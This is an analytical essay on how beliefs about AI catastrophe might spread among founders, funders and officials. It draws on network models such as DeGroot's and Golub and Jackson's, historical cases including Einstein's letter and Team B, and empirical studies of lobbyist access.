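A belief often travels further through acquaintances than through close friends. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in a 1973 paper, *The Strength of Weak Ties*. If a founder is close to two people, those two will probably meet, so close friends tend to form one circle and know the same things. So the only link between two separate circles is usually a weak tie, such as a former classmate seen once a year. Granovetter interviewed men near Boston who had recently changed jobs, and most of those who had found the job through a contact had seen that contact only occasionally or rarely.

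Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued in 2007 that people usually want confirmation from several contacts before they adopt something risky or doubtful, which one weak tie cannot provide. Most officials probably want similar confirmation before they believe in an AI catastrophe. An acquaintance can introduce the argument, but an official is more likely to accept it after hearing it from several trusted people, who may all have got it from the same source.

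The sociologist Ronald Burt studied brokers, people who link separate groups, and called the gaps between those groups "structural holes". In his 2004 study of managers at a large American electronics company, senior executives gave higher ratings to the ideas of managers whose contacts spanned these gaps. The ratings measured which ideas executives liked, which may differ from which ideas worked. The pattern may also arise because good managers attract more varied contacts. A broker between an AI company and a ministry can bring each side new information, but can also leave out whatever is inconvenient, and neither side is well placed to notice the omission.

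People tend to form ties with others like themselves, a pattern called homophily. This happens mainly because similar people meet more often, through shared universities and employers, and because they choose one another's company. AI safety and AI ethics researchers tend to co-author within their own groups, which fits this pattern. Homophily makes persuasion hard to detect, because friends who share a belief may have held it before they met.

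### Averaging other people's beliefs

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple mathematical model of how beliefs spread. Each person starts with a belief expressed as a number, such as the probability of catastrophe. In every round, each person replaces their number with a weighted average of the numbers of the people they listen to, usually including themselves. Each person's weights add up to 1 and never change. If T is the table of weights and p(t) is the list of everyone's beliefs after t rounds, then p(t) = T × p(t−1).

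Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, show that this process ends in agreement if everyone listens to everyone else, directly or through intermediaries, and beliefs do not cycle, as they would if two people kept adopting each other's opinion completely. When the group agrees, the final belief is a weighted average of the starting beliefs, and a person's weight in that average is their influence. People are influential if influential people trust them, because a person's influence is the sum of each listener's influence multiplied by the weight that listener gives them.

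In an invented example, a founder puts a weight of 0.8 on their own belief and 0.2 on a funder's. The funder puts 0.5 on their own belief and 0.5 on the founder's. An official puts 0.3 on the founder's belief, 0.3 on the funder's and 0.4 on their own. At the start, the founder thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20%, the funder 5% and the official 1%.

| Round | Founder | Funder | Official |
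|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 17% | 12.5% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 16.1% | 14.8% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 15.8% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Long run | 15.7% | 15.7% | 15.7% |

The founder's influence is 5/7, the funder's is 2/7, and the official's is zero because neither of the others listens to the official. All three therefore end at 5/7 of 20% plus 2/7 of 5%, or 15.7%. They would end there even if the official had started at 90%. The result is also the same whether or not the founder is right.

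The founder's influence can spread reassurance just as well. If the founder starts at 1%, the funder at 5% and the official at 20%, all three end at about 2.1%. A small change in who listens to whom also matters. If, with the original beliefs, the founder moves 0.1 of the weight on their own belief to the official's, the influences of the founder, funder and official become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the group settles at 13.6%.

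### When does a crowd reach the truth?

Averaging one another's beliefs can bring a group very close to the truth. Golub and Jackson model a large group whose members each start with the truth plus a random error. The errors are independent and average out to zero, so an outsider who collected all the starting beliefs would get very close to the truth. Golub and Jackson prove that the group's own conversations will do the same if, and only if, the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Otherwise that person's error continues to affect the group's belief, however large the group gets.

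In a network where attention is always mutual and everyone divides it equally among their contacts, a person's influence equals their number of contacts divided by the total for everyone. If everyone's contacts add up to 1,000, someone with 50 contacts has an influence of 5%.

Attention is seldom so even, and a leader can dominate while getting little of it from each follower. In one of Golub and Jackson's networks, every follower listens only to themselves and one leader. Suppose each follower gives the leader a weight of 0.1, and the leader gives all the followers together 0.1. The leader's influence is then one half, whether there are ten followers or a million. It depends on how much attention each follower gives the leader compared with how much the leader gives the followers in total.

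Influence can also be almost invisible. Golub and Jackson describe a long chain in which each person gives most weight to the opinion of the person ahead of them. If that weight is 0.9 and the remaining 0.1 goes to the person behind, the person at the head of the chain has almost 90% of the influence, although only one other person listens to them directly. A visitor log or a list of dinner guests would not show most of this person's influence.

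Two conditions together are enough to rule out such failures. The first, which Golub and Jackson call balance, is that no small group receives vastly more attention than it gives to everyone else. The second is that small groups pay at least some attention to almost all of society. A circle of AI founders whom officials consult constantly, but who rarely take outsiders' views seriously, would fail both conditions.

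Quick agreement is no evidence that a group is right. A group whose members all copy one person agrees at once, even if that person is wrong, while a group whose members mostly keep their own views and give everyone else's a small, equal weight reaches the truth very slowly. Homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, slows agreement across a divided society, but the delay is no evidence of which side is closer to the truth.

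For beliefs about AI catastrophe, the assumption that people's errors are independent is harder to accept than the assumption that people average each other's beliefs. Many people in the safety network read the same few books and forum posts before they formed a view, and many in the acceleration network follow the same few investors. If a thousand people start with the same mistake, averaging their beliefs preserves it, even when no one has too much influence. The theorem also concerns very large groups, whereas in a circle of five people, someone must have at least one fifth of the total influence.

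DeGroot's model also starts with everyone holding an opinion, but ten years ago most officials probably had none about AI catastrophe. In *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues change the model so that only a few people start out informed. A person's influence is then roughly proportional to the number of uninformed people who first hear about the subject through them. If officials learn this way, the first person to explain AI risk to a minister could have more lasting influence than a better-informed person who comes later.

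### Counting one source twice

People in DeGroot's model treat a repeated opinion as new information, even when it comes from someone they have already heard or is their own opinion coming back to them through others. Golub and Jackson call this mistake persuasion bias. Real people seem prone to it too. Golub and Jackson cite experiments by Syngjoo Choi, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv, in which people in networks of three updated their beliefs fairly well in some circumstances, but less well when they had to evaluate repeated observations or judge indirect information of uncertain origin.

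A second invented example shows how large the error can be. An official thinks the odds of an AI catastrophe are 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. A founder and a funder then separately warn the official, who considers each warning five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the official should multiply the odds by this likelihood ratio once for each independent warning. Two independent warnings change the odds to 25 to 99, or about 20%.

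But suppose the founder and the funder both got their view from the same researcher and added nothing to it. The official has then received only one piece of evidence, and the odds should be 5 to 99, or about 4.8%. Counting the researcher twice gives the official a probability about four times too high.

The same mistake can make people too calm. Suppose another official starts with an estimate of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Two investors say the danger is exaggerated, and the official assigns each statement a likelihood ratio of one fifth. If both investors are repeating the same engineer, the odds should fall only to 1 to 20, or about 4.8%. If the official counts them separately, the odds fall to 1 to 100, or about 1%.

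Most real cases lie between these extremes. If the funder in the first example had checked the researcher's argument before repeating it, the second warning would deserve some extra weight, though less than a fully independent one. To judge how much, the official has to know where each person's view came from. Published reports usually cite their sources, so a careful reader can notice when several rely on the same one. People seldom cite sources over dinner, and they may not remember who convinced them.

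### Can a group communicate too much?

Trying to fix such problems by getting everyone to share more evidence can backfire, as the philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in 2007. In his model, scientists choose between two methods, one of which is slightly better, though nobody knows which. In each round they use the method they currently favour, see how well it works, and share their results with their contacts. If everyone shares with everyone, a run of bad luck early on can persuade the whole group to drop the better method. Nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the error. When scientists have fewer contacts, some of them miss the misleading results and keep testing the better method, so the group is slower but more often right.

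The effect seems to be real but narrow. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) reports 10,000 simulations for each of several networks. The group settled on the wrong answer only in isolated cases, all of them on harder problems and with everyone connected to everyone. In 2017, Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor had objected that the benefit of fewer connections disappears when the model's settings change.

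Other kinds of problem give the opposite result. *Network Structure and Collective Intelligence in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2020) models people who do best by coordinating on the same option. Groups with more connections settled faster, and those with more than half of all possible ties were almost certain to settle on the best option. Agreeing on a common format for reporting AI incidents is a problem of this kind, while choosing between two unproven ways of making AI safe is closer to Zollman's problem.

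Zollman's warning therefore applies best to technical safety research, where people can run experiments and may give up on a promising method too soon. It applies less well to forecasts of extinction, because nobody can run repeated trials of an AI catastrophe, whereas scientists in the model can always learn more by trying the neglected method again.

### What the models leave out

Money can spread a belief without changing any researcher's mind. Suppose eight researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and two put it at 30%, for an average of 7.6%. Officials will hear 30% if a funder pays only the two worried researchers to brief them, and 2% if an investor pays only the other eight. The foundations Domhoff describes help choose who is in the network, which DeGroot's model takes as given.

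Status affects whom people listen to and what they are willing to say. An official may give a billionaire's opinion extra weight for reasons unrelated to knowledge of AI, and a junior researcher may keep quiet about doubts in front of a possible employer. Conformity can sometimes help. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes a model of Zollman's in which people who adopt the majority view among their contacts often become more accurate, because the majority pools many independent samples of data. According to the paper, conformity is likely to do more harm when people choose their actions to fit in with those around them, since someone who goes along with a method they privately doubt adds to the evidence for that method and collects none for the alternative.

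DeGroot's model also leaves out motivated belief, the tendency to believe what suits us. People in the model give a contact the same weight whether the news is welcome or not. In practice, a founder whose company would suffer from a pause in AI development has a reason to discount arguments for one, as does a safety researcher with evidence that AI is less dangerous, if their career depends on the danger.

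These models also leave out manipulation. Golub and Jackson suggest studying politicians or companies that pick their targets strategically, and in the first invented example such a strategist would target the founder. Raising the founder's starting belief by ten percentage points raises the final figure by about seven. Raising the funder's by ten raises it by about three, and raising the official's has no effect.

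The models also reduce a belief to one number, so two officials who both arrive at 15.7% may still have different catastrophes and remedies in mind.

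## What did earlier networks of experts and insiders do to policy?

Historical cases can show some of what the models leave out, including whether people who disagreed had a chance to respond. Five episodes between 1939 and 1976 are old enough that many of the participants' letters and minutes are now public, so researchers can check the tie, the belief and the policy change separately.

### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

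In the summer of 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He first planned to warn Belgium, whose colony in the Congo supplied much of the world's uranium, through Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen mother. Einstein did not want to write to her but agreed to dictate a note to a Belgian cabinet minister, according to the history site Not Even Past. Within days Alexander Sachs, an economist and banker, suggested writing to President Franklin Roosevelt instead. Szilard helped draft the letter, and Einstein signed it.

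Sachs was what Burt would call a broker, because he had access to the White House that Szilard lacked. He had been an administrator in one of Roosevelt's New Deal agencies and had advised the president, according to the US National Archives' notes on its copy of *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*.

Einstein (1939) wrote to President Roosevelt that uranium might soon become "a new and important source of energy". He also warned that a bomb was possible and that Germany might be working on one. The letter is dated 2 August, but Sachs did not deliver it until 11 October, and accounts differ on why. The Library of Congress (2020) attributes the delay to Sachs's fear that the president might overlook or misunderstand the letter unless someone presented it in person. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, attributes it to Roosevelt's preoccupation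 with events in Europe.

The government acted quickly once Sachs met with Roosevelt. Sachs read the letter aloud and stressed the danger of Germany pursuing this research. Roosevelt told an aide that the matter required action, and a new Advisory Committee on Uranium held its first meeting ten days later. In November the committee recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments.

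Then the project slowed down. The scientists got the promised money only after Szilard threatened to publish an article on how a chain reaction might work, according to his biographer William Lanouette in *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*. In 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush took over the work as head of a new defence research committee. The Nuclear Museum reports that he and his colleagues worried that uranium would produce power but not a weapon, while the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi wanted to go faster.

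A British report probably changed officials' minds. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists, set out specific plans for a bomb that existing aircraft could carry and that could be ready in about two years. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* credits the report with helping the American effort "turn the corner", partly because its authors had high credibility with Bush and Roosevelt. According to The Spokesman-Review's timeline, Roosevelt approved a plan to build the bomb on 9 October 1941, almost two years after Sachs's visit but only about three months after the MAUD report.

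Historians still disagree about how much the letter mattered. The Nuclear Museum has "no doubt" that it was vital, because it led to the first uranium committee. Without that committee, fewer American scientists might have been ready to act on the British report. But the committee spent two years without reaching a decision, so it is weak evidence that Sachs's access sped up the bomb. His access got the subject onto the government's agenda, but a detailed technical report did more to get the project funded on a large scale.

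Szilard and Einstein were correct that a bomb was possible, but the German programme never came close to building one. They could not have known that in 1939, and their warning was reasonable on the evidence they had. The MAUD scientists wrongly dismissed plutonium, which the United States used in the bomb it dropped on Nagasaki.

### Lindemann, Churchill and the bombing of German housing

Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, had direct access to Winston Churchill. The two met in 1921 through the Duke of Westminster and became lifelong friends, according to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history. In 1934 both men pressed for a high-level committee on air defence, but their campaign did not bring it about, because the Air Ministry had already decided to set one up under the scientist Henry Tizard. They did get a second, more senior committee in 1935, and Churchill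 insisted on a seat for Lindemann on Tizard's.

The arrangement went badly. In *Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee*, a letter now among Churchill's papers, Tizard complained that Lindemann's private criticisms had led Churchill to attack the committee in writing "without taking the trouble to ascertain my views first". Tizard said everyone would welcome the two friends discussing the committee's work if it produced fresh ideas, but he objected to having to answer criticisms after Churchill had already accepted them.

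By 1942 Churchill was prime minister and Lindemann, now Lord Cherwell, was his chief scientific adviser. *'Area Bombing' gets scientific support* (Cherrett, 2022) describes the memorandum Lindemann sent Churchill on 30 March in favour of "de-housing" German workers. Lindemann used the damage from German bombing of British towns to work out how many people each ton of bombs made homeless. He then multiplied this by the tonnage that an average British bomber would drop before the enemy shot it down, and by the number of bombers that Britain expected to build. He concluded that raids on 58 German towns could drive about a third of Germany's population out of their homes by the middle of 1943, and he thought this would break their spirit.

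Tizard and the physicist Patrick Blackett checked the figures and judged them five or six times too high, but they lost the argument. The novelist and former civil servant C. P. Snow said in a lecture that a postwar survey of the bombing found the estimates had been ten times too high. The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960) reported his conclusion that "the minority view was not only defeated, but squashed". Snow also quoted Tizard's judgement that the bombing had taken more manpower from Britain than the damage took from Germany. That comparison leaves out the guns and fighter aircraft that Germany had to keep at home rather than send to the front.

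Snow's lectures made the quarrel famous as a warning about secret scientific advice, and people who had known both men soon objected. Robert Watson-Watt, the inventor of British radar, attacked Snow's general thesis in print within months, and the Crimson covered the attack in *Radar Inventor Blasts Snow's Godkin Thesis On Tizard, Lindemann*. The physicist R. V. Jones, a former student of Lindemann's, wrote a series of articles about the dispute, and cuttings of them survive in the University of East Anglia's *Correspondence with and concerning C.P. Snow*. Much of the testimony therefore comes from members of one circle or the other.

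The dates are a bigger problem for Snow's story than the personalities. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry ordered Bomber Command to make the morale of German civilians its main target, and British bombers burned the old city of Lübeck on the night of 28 March. Lindemann could not have caused a policy that was already under way when he wrote, but he may well have saved it. Other commanders wanted the bombers for the war against German submarines, and his memorandum gave Churchill a figure to use against their demands. The official historians Charles Webster and Noble Frankland reached much the same view in 1961, crediting Lindemann with protecting the bombing campaign when its future was in doubt.

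### Strategists and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

No country had fought a nuclear war against another nuclear power, so political leaders in the 1950s and 1960s had to rely on theories about what such a war would be like. Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) argues that an American epistemic community supplied those theories and played a key role in turning nuclear arms control into an international practice. Its members were physicists, economists and strategists who moved between universities, research institutes and government.

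Their most surprising conclusion was that defences against missiles were dangerous, and that two rival countries would both be safer without them. If one country could shoot down incoming missiles, its rival would doubt its own ability to retaliate and would build more missiles to get through. In a crisis, the defended country might be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then have to stop only the few missiles its rival had left. The rival, expecting this, might fire before it lost its missiles.

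The argument against missile defence could work only if the Soviet Union accepted it too. One channel for reaching the Soviets was the Pugwash conferences, which had brought Western and Soviet scientists together since 1957. Today's private meetings between Western and Chinese AI scientists resemble them. Jerome Wiesner attended the 1960 conference in Moscow shortly before he became President John F. Kennedy's science adviser. In 1964 the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against missile defence at a Pugwash meeting in India. Soviet leaders were slow to agree. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin rejected it and insisted that defending one's own people was moral.

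Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. Cross summarises Adler as arguing that American experts persuaded other countries, and points out that the expert community was domestic rather than transnational. On this account, Pugwash helped spread an American idea to other countries.

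Soviet leaders may also have changed their position for reasons largely unrelated to scientists. By 1972 they had more long-range missile launchers than the United States, though the Americans still led in warheads and accuracy, and they had reason to fear American missile defense technology. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and that supporters of this treaty used it to advance disarmament, stability and national advantage. A negotiator who wanted only advantage could sign it without believing that mutual vulnerability kept the peace, so the signatures alone do not show that the belief had spread.

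Adler's case is stronger on where the idea came from. Governments do not naturally think to ban defensive weapons, and this proposal can be traced through people who knew one another. It also had to survive public criticism. In 1969 scientists testified on both sides when the US Senate debated an American missile defence system, and the vice-president had to break a tied vote. People still dispute whether mutual vulnerability made war less likely, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

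### Economists at Bretton Woods

In July 1944, 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agreed on rules for money between nations after the war, but they nearly failed to reach an agreement. Ikenberry (1992), in *A World Economy Restored*, describes how the first talks between Britain and the United States broke down over trade. The State Department wanted free trade, while the British cabinet worried about unemployment and wanted to keep imperial preference, the system of lower tariffs within the British Empire. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who went to Washington in 1941 to negotiate the terms of American wartime aid, called one State Department draft "the lunatic proposals of Mr. Hull", after the secretary of state.

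The deadlock eased when the two countries' treasuries started discussing money instead. Keynes led the British side, and the economist Harry Dexter White led the work at the US Treasury. Both men and most of their colleagues wanted stable currencies that people could freely exchange, an international fund to help countries through short-term difficulties, and enough room for governments to pursue full employment at home. They blamed the gold standard and currency wars for much of the misery between 1919 and 1939.

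Personal ties helped. Jacob Viner, who advised the US Treasury, was a close friend of the British economist Lionel Robbins. Viner and Alvin Hansen, a leading American follower of Keynes, ran a study group at the Council on Foreign Relations, a private policy organisation in New York, where British and American economists could talk informally. Domhoff argues that the Bretton Woods proposals originated in this group. Ikenberry claims more cautiously that its members discussed most of the important ideas in White's plan. In July 1942 White told a British official that the experts should agree among themselves before anyone tried to bring in policymakers. He expected little need to bargain, because he thought the major countries had the same long-term interests.

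The British and Americans shared economic ideas but still bargained over the terms. Keynes wanted an international clearing union that could create $25–30 billion of a new currency and tax countries that ran large surpluses. White proposed a much smaller fund, in which a creditor country, as the United States was going to be, could lose no more than it had paid in. In September 1943 the British gave up unlimited creditor liability, and most of the remaining compromises also favoured White's plan. Shared ideas explain much of the system's design, but American power better explains who would have to pay for it.

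The experts reached a consensus partly because some people who knew the subject well and held other views had no part in it. American bankers favoured more traditional arrangements tied to gold, but Roosevelt's officials distrusted bankers and kept them at a distance. The economist John Williams, who had a more modest plan, attended the Council's study group at first and then dropped out. The group's former research secretary thought Williams might have left because he did not share its new thinking.

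The economists succeeded on monetary policy but not on trade. After the war, opposition in the US Congress and the British Parliament defeated a plan for an International Trade Organization, as Carnegie Endowment's *What Is Bretton Woods?* (2024) recounts, and countries settled for a weaker trade agreement. Haas therefore treated Ikenberry's study as a limiting case for the theory of epistemic communities. Even the monetary agreement was shielded from politics only while the experts were drafting it. Congress and Parliament still had to approve it, and they did so partly because supporters of economic planning and free traders each saw their own goals in the text.

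Ikenberry was careful not to give the experts too much credit. Governments had assembled the group for the negotiations, so it did not exist independently, as an epistemic community should. Politicians also deferred to it mainly because its ideas let them form new coalitions, and less because they trusted its science. Ikenberry named findings that would undermine his argument, including evidence that political leaders already knew what they wanted and hired experts who agreed with them. There is some evidence of this. Henry Morgenthau, the US treasury secretary, recruited economists who shared the Roosevelt administration's belief in planning, though he disliked Keynes's ideas about government spending.

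Benn Steil's *The Battle of Bretton Woods* gives a harsher account. According to the publisher's summary, it presents the agreement as part of a US Treasury plan to eliminate Britain as an economic and political rival. A review in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Harry Dexter White and the History of Bretton Woods* replies that Steil "gets the history consistently wrong". Other scholars think both versions pay too little attention to everyone else at the conference. Schuler's *The Summit and Forgotten Foundations of Bretton Woods* reviews a book by the political scientist Eric Helleiner on the role of poorer countries.

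Historians disagree about how long the Bretton Woods system lasted. The Carnegie Endowment paper cites one scholar who said it had ended by 1949 and another who thinks it began only in the late 1950s. Many date its end to 1971, when President Richard Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold. But the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which both came out of the Bretton Woods conference, still exist.

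### Team B and the Soviet threat

In the mid-1970s, members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders that included the physicist Edward Teller, believed that American intelligence was underestimating Soviet missiles. They wanted other experts to examine the same secret evidence. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put them off in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. According to the Los Angeles Times' *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, Bush gave way under pressure from President Gerald Ford, who faced a challenge from the right of his own party, and from the Pentagon under Donald Rumsfeld.

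Three outside panels, together called Team B, worked in parallel with the government's own analysts. Two dealt with technical questions, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined what Soviet leaders were trying to achieve. The members of the advisory board who had asked for the exercise helped choose the panels, and Bush picked outsiders "not known for underestimating the Soviet threat", in the words of Arms Control Wonk (2012). The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz, William Van Cleave and General Daniel Graham among those present on 18 August, and records that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a veteran official. Nitze later joined the panel.

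Pipes's panel concluded that American analysts had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought as they did. The analysts believed that nobody could win a nuclear war, but the panel believed that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win one. Pipes's later defence of the exercise, *Team B*, attributes the analysts' view to American scientists who had argued since the 1940s that nuclear weapons could serve only to deter. The panel's work was therefore partly an attack on the beliefs behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, by a rival network with its own access to the president. The introduction to extracts from the panel's report in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that the analytic habits the panel criticised, such as looking at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation, still weaken American assessments.

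The panel's predictions about particular weapons were inaccurate. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. It also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that this absence might mean the system was already in use. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes Anne Cahn, a former official at the US arms control agency, who reviewed the panel's specific allegations about weapons and concluded that "they were all wrong". The panel had a better case on Soviet military spending. It complained that earlier estimates were half the true value, and in 1976 the CIA itself roughly doubled its estimate of the burden. But the correction mainly showed that Soviet factories were inefficient, not that there were twice as many weapons.

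The fullest inquiry into the process was the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), which deliberately did not address who was right. The committee considered outside review of intelligence legitimate and found that the two technical panels had been useful, with real give-and-take between the sides. But it judged that the composition of Pipes's panel had "predetermined" the result. The intelligence agencies made this worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. Senator Gary Hart went further in a separate statement, calling the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker.

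All three panels had the same board, secrecy and election year, so those conditions alone don't explain the contrast between them. Choosing people of one opinion probably did part of the damage. The question also contributed, since experts can check a claim about a missile's accuracy more easily than a claim about what Soviet leaders want. Paul Warnke, an arms control official quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*, thought independent analysis of a rival's objectives was impractical in any case.

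Someone leaked Team B's findings to the press, and a newspaper reported that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees", but the Senate committee found this to be incorrect. Ford lost the 1976 election, and the new administration of Jimmy Carter paid the reports little attention. The ideas returned later through a pressure group, the Committee on the Present Danger. Nitze helped to establish it, and a number of its members went on to work for President Ronald Reagan, according to Powerbase's *Team B*. Reagan increased military spending sharply, but Carter's last budgets had begun the increase, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 had already persuaded many Americans that spending should rise. Bush, who had approved the exercise, later said that the approach "lends itself to manipulation for purposes other than estimative accuracy".

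### Comparing the cases

| Case | Speed | Accuracy | Informed opponents | Openness | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter | Committee met in ten days; approval of a bomb took two years | Right about physics, wrong about Germany | Cautious officials, who slowed the work | Secret | American nuclear weapons remain |
| Lindemann's memorandum | Quick support for a policy already under way | Damage about ten times too high | Tizard and Blackett, who lost | Secret | Area bombing lasted until 1945 |
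| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | About a decade from argument to treaty | Still disputed | Many, arguing in public | Open debate, closed negotiations | 30 years |
| Bretton Woods | About three years | Still disputed | Bankers, mostly left out | Private drafting, public approval | Gold link ended in 1971; institutions remain |
| Team B's objectives panel | Report within months; any effect took years | Weapons forecasts mostly wrong | None on the panel; junior analysts opposite | Secret, then leaked | Members' views returned under Reagan |

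These five cases are too different to support a general rule, but they weaken the common hope that informed critics are enough to correct a network's mistakes. Tizard and Blackett knew the subject, saw the figures and were much closer to the truth than Lindemann, the prime minister's friend, but they still lost to him. The opponents of missile defence, unlike Tizard and Blackett, had the advantage of a public debate in which many senators had to make up their own minds.

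These cases are also famous, which makes them a biased sample. Historians write about networks that seem to have changed something, but most private advice changes nothing and leaves little record. Disasters also attract attention, which is why Lindemann and Team B are so well documented. Sensible, modest advice that was quickly forgotten hardly appears at all. Generalising from the famous cases would therefore greatly overstate the effect, good or bad, that well-connected experts usually have.

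Academic research has not fully corrected for this. Cross complains that most studies of epistemic communities look at single cases, and mentions that Anthony Zito, who studied European acid rain policy, admitted to choosing an easy test on purpose. Haas and his colleagues tried to do better by comparing countries where expert communities were active with countries where they were not. Success stories can also become neater when they are retold. Cross summarizes Ikenberry as crediting an "influential epistemic community" with the Bretton Woods agreement, although Ikenberry wrote that the economists did not fully constitute one.

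The bias matters because people now look to these histories for guidance. *Linkpost*, a post on an effective altruism forum, recommends Adler's article on the grounds that the arms controllers were "in many ways similar to the EA community". The similarity may be real, but to learn how often such communities succeed, readers would also need histories of similar groups that failed.

Szilard's connections did not always change policy. In March 1945, with Germany close to defeat, he wanted to warn Roosevelt about using the bomb and about the arms race that would follow. As he had done successfully in 1939, he got Einstein to sign a letter to the president. Roosevelt died on 12 April without having acted on it. Szilard then went to see James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, but failed to persuade him. Szilard was as well connected as he had been in 1939 and knew far more about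 the bomb, but the United States still used it that August.

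## How large is the effect of personal connections when it is measured?

Historical cases show how a network can work, but not how much connections usually matter. Economists have tried to measure this by studying large numbers of lobbyists, firms, judges and mayors. Their best studies show that access to powerful people is valuable, and that officials sometimes change their decisions after hearing new ideas. None of these studies is about AI.

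### Why influence is hard to measure

A minister who often dines with AI founders and opposes regulation may have sought out people who already agreed, a problem that researchers call selection. Causation can also run backwards. An official who has already rejected regulation may appoint advisers who share that view, and the advisers then seem to have caused it. A shared shock can also influence everyone at once. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, founders, funders and officials all paid more attention to AI, and many would have done so without talking to one another.

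To get around these problems, researchers look for something that changes people's connections, or the ideas they hear, for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Random assignment does this best. Where it is impossible, researchers can use a method called difference-in-differences, which takes an event such as a politician's retirement and compares the change among people it affected with the change among similar people it did not affect.

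Suppose support for licensing AI companies rises from 40% to 60% among officials who take a course on AI risk, and from 40% to 52% over the same months among officials on the waiting list. The estimated effect of the course is 8 percentage points, because 12 of the 20 points gained by the officials who took it probably came from something that affected both groups. A before-and-after comparison of only those who took the course would give 20. The estimate of 8 assumes that support would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the course, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved in parallel before it began.

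### What access is worth

Many Washington lobbyists used to work for members of Congress. Lobbyists tend to say that clients pay for their expertise, while critics say that clients pay for their connections. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by looking at what happens when a senator leaves office. A former aide who has become a lobbyist still knows how Congress works but no longer has a former boss there.

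The study used lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 to compare former congressional aides who had become lobbyists. It matched those whose former boss left Congress with those whose former boss stayed and belonged to the same party and chamber. When a senator left, the former aide's lobbying revenue fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist in the sample. Revenue had not been declining beforehand, and it was still about 20% lower three years later. For former aides to members of the House of Representatives, who have less individual power than senators, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

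The losses were largest for lobbyists tied to the politicians with the most power over money. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found a 36% drop for lobbyists tied to members of the Senate Finance Committee and a 35% drop for those tied to members of the House committee that writes tax law. They found no detectable drop for lobbyists tied to politicians who sat on none of the main budget committees.

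These results are strong evidence that clients pay for access, though only 88 lobbyists in the sample lost a connection to a senator. Part of the lost value may also come from expertise rather than access, since knowing what a particular senator wants is of little use once that senator retires. The study has no direct evidence on whether clients got the laws they were paying for.

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) tested the same question differently, with records of about 37,000 lobbyists. When politicians changed committees, lobbyists connected to them tended to follow them to their new subjects. If lobbyists were mainly experts, a health specialist would keep working on health after a senator they were connected to moved from a health committee to a defence committee. Connected lobbyists took up more of the politician's new subjects than unconnected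 lobbyists did. The difference was 17% to 77% of the average overlap, with the strictest comparisons towards the lower end. Lobbyists did not follow politicians of the opposite party.

Expertise mattered too. About 17% of the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a politician belonged to the other party, and the share was about nine points higher among specialists. Politicians seem more willing to listen to an opponent who knows the subject. But connections brought higher pay more consistently than expertise did, which suggests connections are harder to replace.

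This study's main weakness is that it infers connections from campaign donations. A donation may reflect an old friendship or an attempt to start one. When Bertrand and colleagues checked their measure against the ties between lobbyists and their former bosses, donations picked up only about 40% of them. Official registers also miss people. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) found that lobbying firms' revenue rose by 10–20% when former congressional officials joined without registering as lobbyists.

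### Ties to an official in a crisis

Connections may be worth more when one official has to make large decisions quickly. On 21 November 2008, during the financial crisis, news leaked that Barack Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as treasury secretary. Geithner knew many bankers. *The value of connections in turbulent times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) found that shares of financial firms connected to him gained about 6% relative to other financial firms after the first full day of trading, and about 12% after ten days. The connected firms' shares fell somewhat relative to the others in January, when problems with Geithner's taxes threatened his nomination, but that effect was smaller and less certain.

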